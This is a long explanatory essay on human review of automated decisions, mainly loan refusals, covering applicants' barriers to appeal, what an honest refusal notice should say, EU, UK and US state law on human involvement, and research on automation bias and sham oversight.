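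The same woman had not wanted to appeal. She had come from El Salvador, was grateful to live in the United States, and didn't want to "stir up trouble". Some people near Chennai had more specific fears. Residents of one village said that a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. Karusala and colleagues also cite earlier research on vulnerable people who faced AI decisions in areas such as lending and hiring. These people felt indebted or deferred to the AI's authority more than they felt wronged.

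A lender has much less power over its customers than a housing authority has over a homeless family, so fear is probably a smaller obstacle to appealing against a refused loan. But TSB may run another credit check on customers who appeal, which might deter applicants who worry about their credit scores. Others may suspect that complaining will count against them the next time they apply. The lender can address both worries by telling customers that an appeal won't harm their credit scores or future applications, if that is true.

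The last obstacle is evidence, which is harder to provide for some accusations than for others. An owner with a licence for her holiday rental can send a copy. An owner who has never rented out her home has to prove that nothing happened, and this was the only situation in which some interviewees began to question the AI system itself. Many of them thought a group could more feasibly challenge the system. A group could compare cases and spot repeated errors, whereas a person who sees only her own case can't tell whether the system is faulty or she was unlucky.

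The loan applicant is somewhere in between. She may have no document showing that a stranger's account isn't hers, but the lender or the credit agency could compare names, addresses and dates of birth. It would make sense for the lender to make this comparison itself once she raises a plausible doubt.

Organisations can also make the evidence needlessly hard to supply. A case manager near Boston noticed that housing staff were asking one client for information that the state's rules did not require. An undocumented immigrant who couldn't produce such papers might otherwise have been denied. Officials near Chennai sometimes claimed that they had never received an application, and families had to follow up repeatedly. An automatic receipt would prevent that problem at almost no cost.

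The people in this study were not a random sample. A charity introduced the researchers to the villagers, and around Boston they began with lawyers and case managers, who helped them find applicants. People who never found any help are therefore likely to be missing, so the study may understate how many give up early. Applicants who managed alone would be missing too, so the study may also make helpers look more necessary than they are.

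Some of the obstacles disappear if the organisation asks people about their case before refusing them. Housing applicants near Boston had the right to explain their circumstances before the authority denied them because of a criminal record. Harvard CRCS suggests that an algorithm could request more information when a case falls close to the cut-off. One interviewee who rents out their home proposed that the city contact owners and discuss the evidence before issuing any warning. Another wanted employees to challenge the AI before the letter went out.

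The lender could send the applicant a short message to say that a missed payment may lead to a refusal and ask whether the account is hers. She would not have to discover an appeal process, find the courage to use it or write an argument. This is still review before the decision if a member of staff considers her reply, but unlike an ordinary check behind the scenes, it lets her respond. The lender would still need an appeal process, because some wrong refusals have causes that no simple question would reveal.

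### What an honest notice should contain

According to an article in Pursuit, it is often unclear whether people can contest the data, the way the algorithm handled the data, or the use of an algorithm at all. Guidelines that promise a chance to contest a decision do little to clarify this. If the reviewer can consider only some of these objections, the notice should make that plain. Otherwise, an applicant who objects to automated lending itself will wait for an answer that nobody has the authority to give.

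The invented lender might write something like this:

> A computer model refused your application on 3 March. The main reason was a missed payment in October on a store card in your credit record. If the card isn't yours, or if there is something else we should know, you can ask a person to decide again. You can write, call or use the link below before 3 June, or a friend or adviser can do this for you. It costs nothing, we won't run another credit check, and it won't affect future applications. A loan officer will read what you send and can approve the loan, but can't change our minimum income or the interest rate. You will have an answer within ten working days. Last year we refused 20,000 applications. Of those applicants, 560 asked for a review, and we then approved 100 of their loans.

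Some places already require some of this content by law. The last paragraph is the most unusual part and the hardest to get right. It gives a reversal rate of about 18% (100 out of 560). But an applicant with no idea whether her refusal was wrong has only a 5% chance of reversal, because the people who appealed were more likely than average to have a good case. If she takes 18% as her own chance, she will overestimate it, even though the figure is accurate.

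The lender could reduce the problem by reporting success rates for different kinds of appeal. Applicants who can prove that an account belongs to someone else could then see how often that argument succeeds, and applicants with nothing new to say could see how often appeals like theirs succeed. The second rate might be close to zero. Publishing it would save an evening's work for each applicant who then decides not to appeal, and half an hour for the lender.

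Lenders have a reason to resist clearer notices, which would probably bring in more appeals. But the invented lender could handle the increase. Even if appeals quadrupled to 2,240, reviewing them would take 1,120 hours, still less than a five-minute check of every refusal.

No experiment seems to have tested how refused applicants feel after seeing a real reversal rate. A low rate may well reassure people less than a promise that somebody will look at their case. But if the lender's reviewers hardly ever change a decision, applicants have little reason to feel reassured, and the lender has no good reason to withhold the rate.

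## What the law requires of a human reviewer

In some places the law requires lenders to offer human review. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the United Kingdom, describes two roles the law gives the human. If somebody takes a meaningful part in a decision, it is not "solely automated" and the strictest rules don't apply. Otherwise, the organisation must let the person concerned ask for human review afterwards.

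A lender can therefore avoid some duties to offer an appeal by having loan officers properly consider every refusal before it is sent. Applicants may not think this makes up for losing the appeal, since the job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues valued human decision-makers and appeals separately. It matters whether a law gives applicants a right they can invoke or only requires the lender to supervise its system.

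### The European rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22, though worded as a right, is a prohibition in principle and binds firms even if nobody invokes it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. A firm may automate a decision if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it.

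A firm that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards, though not necessarily these three.

Our lender would probably rely on the contract exception. That requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract, which is hard to argue because loan officers decided on loans long before there were models to do it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would allow an automated decision to count as necessary even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would then no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

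The member states' governments seem to have had doubts as well. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. Neither this draft nor the Commission's proposal is law, so the original article applies unless Parliament and the Council adopt an amendment.

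### When a human's involvement is meaningful

Article 22 doesn't define human involvement. In guidelines they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a firm can't avoid the article by having someone simply click "confirm". Whoever oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who steps in after a complaint should also consider any new information the complainant has supplied. The guidelines aren't binding, but they remain the usual starting point for interpreting the article.

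For a loan officer, authority means being able to approve the loan. An officer who can only recommend approval to a manager who always follows the model lacks that authority. Competence includes knowing what the score measures and how it tends to go wrong. The officer also needs access to the applicant's credit record and bank statements as well as the score.

The officer must then actually consider the case, which is the hardest part of the test to prove. Someone with full authority, good training and a complete file can still agree with the model after ten seconds. People often defer to automated recommendations, so a firm can't assume a qualified reviewer will think independently.

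Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud, and the drivers argued that this was an automated decision. Uber replied that employees on its risk team had investigated and made the decision themselves. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and the drivers had never spoken with them. The appeal court concluded that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act.

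The court made Uber prove its claim, which is useful because drivers can't see what happens inside a risk team. But this is a single national judgment, and it doesn't establish that every decision-maker has to talk to the person concerned. The drivers had lost their work over an accusation of dishonesty. A court might expect less conversation about a refused loan, which involves no accusation.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* turns much the same test into a statutory definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The firm doesn't have to reveal source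 code or other trade secrets to provide this information.

The ban on defaulting to the output is a welcome addition but hard to enforce. Nine in ten of the invented lender's refusals are sound, so if a conscientious reviewer and a lazy one each saw a random sample of them, both would agree with the model most of the time.

### Credit scores, loans and platforms

The 2023 ruling that Article 22 is a prohibition came from a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor report from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the applicant's score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

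The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

National courts decide how strongly a lender has to rely on the score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling might not apply to a lender that treats the score as one factor among several. But the agency can't rely on the mere presence of a loan officer, because an officer who nearly always follows the score still draws strongly on it.

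The ruling gives an applicant a second organisation to complain to, but the remedy is limited. A reviewer at the agency can remove a missed payment and recalculate the score but can't approve the loan.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 avoids much of this argument. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the lender for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, even if a loan officer also took part. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her application must tell her about these rights where they apply.

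The directive is less specific about the reviewer. It doesn't list qualifications or require that the reviewer had no part in the original decision. It presumably implies that the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, because the right to a review would otherwise be pointless.

*Directive 2023/2225* (EU Monitor, 2023) required governments to adopt the necessary national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. The applicant has to rely on her country's version, because a directive doesn't normally bind a private lender directly. If her government is late, she may have to rely on the GDPR instead. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

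Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act separately gives users, including sellers, at least six months to complain free of charge about a platform's decisions, such as removing a post or suspending or closing an account. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient reason to. Small firms are generally exempt.

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This awkwardly combines appeal and oversight. The user can insist on a decision that isn't fully automated, but "supervision" is weaker than "review", and a platform might argue that staff needn't study every complaint closely. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Many of the holiday-rental owners whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed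 wanted a similar independent third party.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU and has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

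A lender no longer needs consent, a contract or a special law to automate an ordinary refusal. Strict limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The Public Law Project complained in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that, outside those cases, the change removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

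After the decision, the lender must still give the applicant information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For someone who has already been refused, these safeguards are much the same as under the old article, but people who would rather avoid an automated decision in the first place have lost more protection.

Oddly, the act uses the word "meaningful" for human involvement in the original decision but not for human intervention afterwards. The parallel rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* in the Data Protection Act 2018, are clearer. They refer to meaningful human involvement in the *reconsideration* of a decision, and anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the new conclusion came from profiling. A police reviewer who only ran the same profile again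 would have difficulty meeting that test.

A lender would be unwise to rely on the missing word. A person probably could not contest a refusal before a reviewer who had no power to change it, and LOTI believes human review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new act.

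### California and Colorado

American federal law doesn't generally entitle people who are refused a loan to have a person at the lender reconsider the decision. Two states have gone further, and new obligations begin in both on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

California's finalized rules apply to businesses that use software to make significant decisions without human involvement. These businesses must generally let people opt out of the automated decision. But according to the National Law Review, a business may be able to refuse an opt-out, without the consumer's agreement, if it offers an appeal to a qualified human who can reverse the decision.

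An opt-out lets the consumer avoid the model altogether, whereas an appeal gives her a second decision only after a refusal.

The agency required less of the reviewer as it redrafted the rules. Syrenis, a privacy software company, reports that early drafts required a "qualified" reviewer, while a later one required only someone who knew how to "interpret and use the output". A loan officer could learn to read a score in an afternoon, but would need longer to learn when the score is likely to be wrong.

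California's law may not help the loan applicant anyway. It exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), Colorado's rules are likely to have wider influence, partly because they cover data that California's exempt.

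Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers decisions that software "materially influences", so a decision can still be covered when a human makes the final call. After an adverse outcome, such as a refused loan or a worse price, the person affected can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. The firm must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable".

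Those last words could remove much of the protection the law gives, and more of it as more people appeal. The invented lender could hardly call 280 staff hours of appeals a year unreasonable, but it would have a better argument if every refused applicant appealed and the reviews took 10,000 hours.

The Colorado Department of Law has had to supply the details. Its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required the refusal notice to describe the role of any human reviewer as well as the software's, so an applicant would learn whether anyone had looked at her case. Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026) interprets the same draft as requiring an independent reviewer who gets no help from the software under review.

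A revised draft followed on 6 October. It presumes that a score materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matches it, unless the firm proves otherwise. The draft would also make firms pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they correct someone's data, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). A pause could help a customer whose bank is about to close her account, but it does little for someone who was refused a loan.

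The department has since adopted its rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that they set out when a company can decline a request for human review, so they will largely determine what "commercially reasonable" means in practice. Elon Musk's xAI has also challenged the state in court, and Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) warned in October that enforcement still depended on that case.

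### A right to ask or a duty to supervise

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, is the clearest example of a duty to supervise. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, a lender that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness will have to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. These staff must be able to override the system's output. Under the act, a refused applicant may be able to ask for an explanation, but she can't ask these staff to look at her case.

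The table compares this with the other laws as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Who can ask for a human, and when | What the human must be able to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Someone affected by a significant, solely automated decision based on consent or a contract, after the decision | Change the decision after considering all relevant data, according to the guidelines | In force |
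| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | A consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing | Explain the assessment, hear the consumer and review the decision | Due to apply through national law since 20 November 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 (EU) | A platform user, for at least six months after the decision | Supervise the handling of the complaint, with suitable qualifications | In force |
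| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | Someone affected by a significant, solely automated decision, after the decision | Intervene, hear the person and let her contest the result | In force |
| California's rules | A consumer whom a business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out, after the decision | Interpret the output and reverse the decision | Obligations begin on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's act | Someone with an adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Override the decision after considering the primary evidence | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, subject to litigation |
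| AI Act (EU) | Nobody | Understand, monitor and override the system | High-risk rules not yet applicable |

The refused loan applicant is best protected in an EU country that has put the Consumer Credit Directive into effect. She can ask the lender why it refused her, explain that the store card isn't hers, and have a person reconsider the loan. She can do this even if a loan officer has already looked at her file.

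In Britain she can also ask for a second look, because no member of staff saw her application before the model refused it. Suppose the lender starts having an employee check every refusal for five minutes and stops hearing appeals. If a court accepted the check as meaningful involvement, the rules on automated decisions would no longer entitle her to a second look. She would still have the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but that right doesn't include having somebody reconsider the loan.

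On the invented figures, the check corrects 500 wrong refusals and the appeals only 100, so applicants as a group would be better off with the check, even though it gives them fewer rights to invoke. But the other 1,500 people wrongly refused, who might well include the applicant with the disputed payment, would have nobody to turn to at the lender, however good their evidence.

The same change would not end her right to a review in Colorado, because the model would still have influenced the decision. But she would have difficulty making the lender take the review seriously. In the EU and Britain she can complain to the data protection regulator or go to court herself. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's act, and must usually give the lender 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. If the lender answers her request with a form letter, she can report it, but the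 act gives her no right to sue.

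## Whether reviewers correct errors, and when reassurance misleads

Even if the lender takes the applicant's request seriously and a trained loan officer with the authority to approve the loan reviews the applicant's file, the officer may still uphold a wrong refusal. The officer may also reverse a sound refusal, an error the applicant is unlikely to complain about.

### Why a reviewer upholds a wrong decision

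Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged a series of defendants with support from what was presented as an AI system. Wrong advice made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view.

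A lender could therefore have its officers assess each file before seeing the score. That would work for checks before the decision but less well for appeals, because officers know that everyone who appeals was refused. To hide the result from them, the lender would have to mix in some files that the model had approved.

Reviewers don't always defer to software. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. People followed the prediction no more closely when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants in a third study did not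 show this pattern. That study took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made officials more cautious.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports similar behaviour among Dutch police officers in an experiment with a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. A loan officer who already thinks people with missed payments are bad risks will agree with the model without deferring to it. Her agreement looks like independent confirmation, but the applicant gains very little from it.

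The officer may also lack the information needed to spot the mistake. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment were in that position. The 292 people, about half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, had to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using short profiles with nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. For each batch of profiles, participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and those from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were equally accurate on average, and selected nearly identical recommendations.

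Some participants could use the algorithm only if they submitted its recommendation unchanged, and they chose it 66% of the time. Letting others adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points. It also made them more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, against 41) but slightly less accurate. They missed the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who couldn't make changes.

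That loss is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). More worryingly, people adjusted the least accurate quarter of recommendations less often than the rest (60% versus 64%). When they did adjust one of these, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

A likely explanation is that participants had the same nine facts as the model. If a student with an unpromising profile was excellent at maths, nothing in the profile would have shown it. Similarly, a loan officer can't tell from rereading a credit record that a missed payment in it was a stranger's. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, since participants adjusted 63% of all recommendations.

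Participants also showed a little automation bias. They adjusted recommendations from both sources equally often but changed the algorithm's by slightly less. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova write that participants adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less often, which doesn't quite match the article. The participants were making predictions rather than hearing appeals, and no student could write in to say that a prediction was wrong.

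Reviewers also need enough time to catch errors. Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who studies how governments use algorithms, told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that he also doubts people are good at judging whether to ban a particular Gmail account. The invented lender gives each appeal 30 minutes. If a clearer notice quadrupled appeals and the lender hired no more reviewers, each appeal would get seven and a half minutes, hardly enough to read three months of bank statements.

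Even an officer who suspects a mistake may prefer not to correct it. She can justify upholding the refusal by pointing to the score, but if she reverses it, she has to write down her reasons, and her manager may ask about them if the borrower defaults. Nobody will learn that a refused applicant would have repaid, so upholding a wrong refusal carries almost no risk for her.

Still, some professionals do override bad scores, even when doing so takes effort. Workers at an American child-abuse hotline used a risk score to help decide which calls to pass on for investigation. A study found that they were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which summarises the study, stresses that these workers were free to consider additional information. It also notes that such correction is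 more feasible when staff have experience of making the decision without the system. A lender that automated its refusals ten years ago may have few staff with that experience.

### When a reviewer overrules a correct decision

An officer who agrees with the model all day may start to question her role and feel a need to contribute. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes some bad interventions to this need.

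People can improve with an algorithm's help and still do worse than the algorithm would have done alone. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the public, recruited online, to predict risk in two settings, loan applications and the release of defendants before trial. A statistical risk assessment made their predictions more accurate under almost every arrangement the researchers tried. But participants couldn't tell how accurate the assessment or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the assessment more when it performed better. They also responded to it in racially biased ways. Green and Chen caution that judges and loan officers might behave differently.

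The evidence on professionals is hard to interpret. The German bank advisers who sometimes overruled their model did not do clearly worse than it did. Green and Chen cite research finding that judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode a risk assessment that recommended releasing a defendant. This worked against the reform's aim of detaining fewer people, but a judge who overrides a prediction isn't necessarily wrong. She may know something the assessment left out, or care about something other than the risk it measures.

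The damage from overruling sound decisions depends on how many of them the reviewer sees. This comparison treats approving a soundly refused loan as a loss equal to the gain from approving a wrongly refused one. In the five-minute check of all 20,000 refusals, the lender's staff correct 500 mistakes, but they cancel out that gain if they also reverse about 2.8% of the 18,000 sound refusals (500 ÷ 18,000). On appeal, reviewers see 200 wrong refusals and only 360 sound ones, and they correct 100 mistakes. They would have to reverse almost 28% of the sound refusals to cancel out that gain (100 ÷ 360).

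So a reviewer on appeal can be ten times as careless. A factor of two comes from the new documents, which let her catch half the mistakes she sees instead of a quarter. The other factor of five comes from the assumption that wrongly refused applicants are five times as likely to appeal. If people with good cases are too frightened or too busy to appeal, this advantage shrinks. The gains and losses are also unequal in practice, because one default can cost a lender more than it earns on several good loans.

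### Green's argument against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green thinks these policies have failed to protect the public and may have made flawed algorithms easier to adopt.

The policies Green criticizes are based on the assumption that a person can notice when an algorithm is wrong and step in. He argues that the evidence shows otherwise, because people accept bad recommendations, override good ones and add their own biases. If reviewers can't reliably correct errors, requiring human review won't prevent the harm it is meant to prevent.

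He then argues that when governments adopt such rules anyway, officials who would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm decide by itself can approve it because a person has the final say. The rule gives them a false sense of security and gives the algorithm undeserved legitimacy. When the algorithm harms somebody, the agency and the software vendor can blame the employee who should have caught the mistake.

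Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

There is good evidence that people oversee algorithms unreliably, but given the hotline workers, it would be too strong to say that they can't do it. Many experiments test whether a person beats the algorithm on average, which is a demanding standard. An overseer who caught a few disastrous errors but made many trivial ones could fail that test and still be useful. But Sele and Chugunova looked specifically at large errors, and their participants did badly on those too.

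The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish because it concerns officials rather than reviewers. It holds only if some agencies would have dropped or fixed an algorithm had they been unable to promise human oversight. If an agency would have used the algorithm anyway, it gained nothing from the promise, and weak oversight may be better than none. Ofqual's reliance on appeals in 2020 is at least consistent with Green's account.

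Whether reviewers are competent in principle doesn't matter for assigning blame. An agency can give a very capable employee two minutes per case and still hold her responsible.

### What an applicant can add

Review on request differs from the supervision in most of these experiments because the applicant can supply information that was missing from the model's data. This is the strongest reply to Green. The officer only has to find out whether a store card belongs to the applicant, rather than predict repayment better than the model does. Sele and Chugunova themselves expect the results of human involvement to depend on the reviewer's expertise and the information she can see and use.

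Solove and Matsumi (2024) support this reply with a broader argument that automated decisions rely too much on what can be put into numbers and leave out the rest. An applicant who missed a payment because she was in hospital can supply some of what is missing. But Solove and Matsumi also think that human and machine decisions are very difficult to combine. Her case illustrates why, since the officer has a score and a hospital letter but no rule for how many points a hospital stay is worth.

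The reply doesn't hold for every appeal. If an applicant writes only that the refusal is unfair, the officer has the same file the model processed, and Green's objection applies in full. His article also covers review requested by the person affected, so his critics can't say he was writing about a different kind of review.

The reply also doesn't answer his point about legitimacy. If the lender's reviewers handled all 560 appeals perfectly, they would correct 200 of the 2,000 wrong refusals. The lender could then cite its excellent appeals process whenever somebody asked about the model, but the other 1,800 wrongly refused people would be no better off.

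No experiment seems to have tested reviewers on appeals in which the decision subject supplies new evidence, so we don't know how far the reply is true. To test it, researchers could take applications for loans that were later repaid and add a stranger's missed payment to some of the records, so that the model refuses those applications. They would also include applications that deserved refusal. Unlike a real lender, they would then know which refusals were wrong.

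Loan officers would receive some files alone, some with a heartfelt letter, and some with a letter and supporting documents. The documents would prove the mistake in the files with planted errors, while those in the sound refusals would look just as official but prove nothing. If the documents led officers to reverse many more of the planted errors and hardly any more of the sound refusals, the reply to Green would be right. If the letter led them to reverse more of both, they would be responding to persuasion. If they upheld most of the planted errors despite the proof, Green's doubts would extend to the most favourable kind of appeal.

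Testing legitimacy requires a separate study with different participants. Researchers could describe a model with a known error rate to officials who buy such systems, and tell half of them that people can appeal to a human. If that half were more willing to buy the model than the others, or less interested in having it fixed, an appeals process can do the harm Green describes even when its reviewers are good.

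### When a person only appears to decide

An applicant can usually see only whether a person appears to influence her case, not whether one does. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) treats these as separate questions, and counts a human as "in the loop" only if that person has meaningful discretion in particular cases. The table gives the four combinations of actual and apparent influence, with examples from lending.

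| | A person has real influence | Nobody has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | *Manifest humanity*: a loan officer hears the appeal and can approve the loan | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: an agent on the telephone discusses the refusal but can't change it |
| **No person appears to be involved** | *Faux automation*: staff decide cases that customers think software decided | *Full automation*: software refuses the loan and the notice makes this plain |

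Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the term "skeuomorph" to people. A skeuomorph is a design feature that has lost its function but remains as decoration, like the shutter click of a phone camera. They describe a clerk at a motor vehicles office who turns a customer away because her insurance card is digital and the rules require paper. Because she is dealing with a person, the customer thinks a good argument might work, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions. In such cases, they write, the human is a "bait-and-switch" that soothes people "without offering real recourse".

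People can also be misled by faux automation, in which humans do work that appears to be done by software. Users of Expensify, an app for expense reports, believed that software was reading their receipts, but contract workers were transcribing some of them. The users' main complaint was about privacy. People who mistake a human decision for an automated one may also direct their objections at software that had little to do with it.

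A reviewer who is allowed to reverse refusals but never does so is hard to place in the table. She has formal authority, but in practice she helps the applicant no more than the clerk does. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that real involvement comes in degrees and that people can recognise that a human is present but misjudge the human's role.

In 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that the American health insurer Cigna used a system to flag mismatches between treatments and diagnoses, and that company doctors then signed off on the rejections in batches. Citing company documents, they wrote that doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients then sued, alleging that Cigna had denied claims without a proper individual review by a doctor.

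Cigna disputed the reporting. It said the system checked billing codes for common, low-cost procedures, and did so after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. The journalists took the 1.2 seconds from internal documents, and the patients alleged the lack of proper review; neither is a court finding. In the Uber case, a court did find that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, but the people affected were drivers rather than customers.

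### Whether a review that changes nothing is worth offering

A review can be genuine even if it very rarely reverses a decision. If the lender improved its model until only 20 of its 20,000 refusals were wrong, even an excellent reviewer would uphold nearly every refusal. Applicants, including the many who lose, can reasonably take comfort from the review if she would reverse a wrong refusal that reached her.

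Suppose that the reviewer reverses one refusal in a hundred, more or less regardless of the evidence. A reversal would save the applicant £1,000, and asking for the review takes an evening worth £20, so on average the review leaves her £10 worse off. It is still worth having if she values being heard at more than £10. Some people surely do, and they might ask for the review even if they knew the odds. But a lender that conceals the odds doesn't let them make an informed choice.

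The value of being heard counts in favour of such a review. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues discuss a hospital where a doctor appeared on a robot's screen to tell a patient that he was dying. His family was upset, and many people would agree that somebody should deliver such news in person. Nobody supposed that a doctor at the bedside could have changed the prognosis. A person's presence can therefore show respect without misleading anyone, even when that person has no power over the outcome.

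A lender could do the same. A member of staff could call refused applicants, explain the main reason, listen to their response, and say at the start that the call can't change the decision. People can appreciate being heard on those terms, as did the students who gave their opinions after the experimenter had set their goal. But respect can't justify calling the conversation a review. "A member of our team will look at your appeal" may be literally true if someone looks for one second, but applicants will take it to mean that a good case could succeed. A lender that says this knowing a good case couldn't succeed is taking advantage of their mistake.

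Whether the comfort justifies a little deception depends partly on what the person could lose. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention buttons at pedestrian crossings that do nothing except make people feel in control. Pressing one does no harm, because the lights change anyway. But an applicant who waits six weeks for an empty review may lose a decent offer from another lender or miss the deadline for taking her complaint to an outside body, and she is unlikely to discover the deception.

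American judges must step aside even when they would only seem partial, because the public might otherwise lose faith in the court. This rule adds to the requirement that judges be impartial, so a biased judge can't stay on a case just because he looks fair. A lender that speaks kindly to applicants but gives them an empty review is doing something closer to letting that judge stay.

A misleading review can also hurt people who never ask for one. Legislators who have granted a right to human review may feel less need to require that models be accurate, and a regulator who sees few unresolved complaints may focus on other problems. How often this happens is unknown. The lender can prevent this harm by using appeals to improve the model. For example, once one applicant proves that a store card belongs to a stranger, the lender can search its other refusals for cards whose names and addresses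 don't match.

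## How human review arrangements are evaluated

If a lender surveyed its refused applicants and most said its appeals process was fair, it still wouldn't know how many wrong refusals had gone uncorrected. Measuring that would require a different study, with data on people who never appealed.

### Measuring reassurance

Researchers mostly measure reassurance indirectly, with rating scales. Participants read about a decision and rate how far they agree with statements such as "the process was fair", and the researchers average the answers. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from earlier research between informational fairness (whether people think they know enough about how the decision was made), procedural fairness (what they think of the process) and overall fairness. An applicant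 who received a clear letter but had no way to appeal might rate informational fairness high and procedural fairness low, a difference that a single overall rating would not show.

Fairness and trust are not quite the same as reassurance, and trust scales are also ambiguous. Someone who agrees that she trusts the lender's decisions may be thinking of the model, the loan officers, or the lender's honesty.

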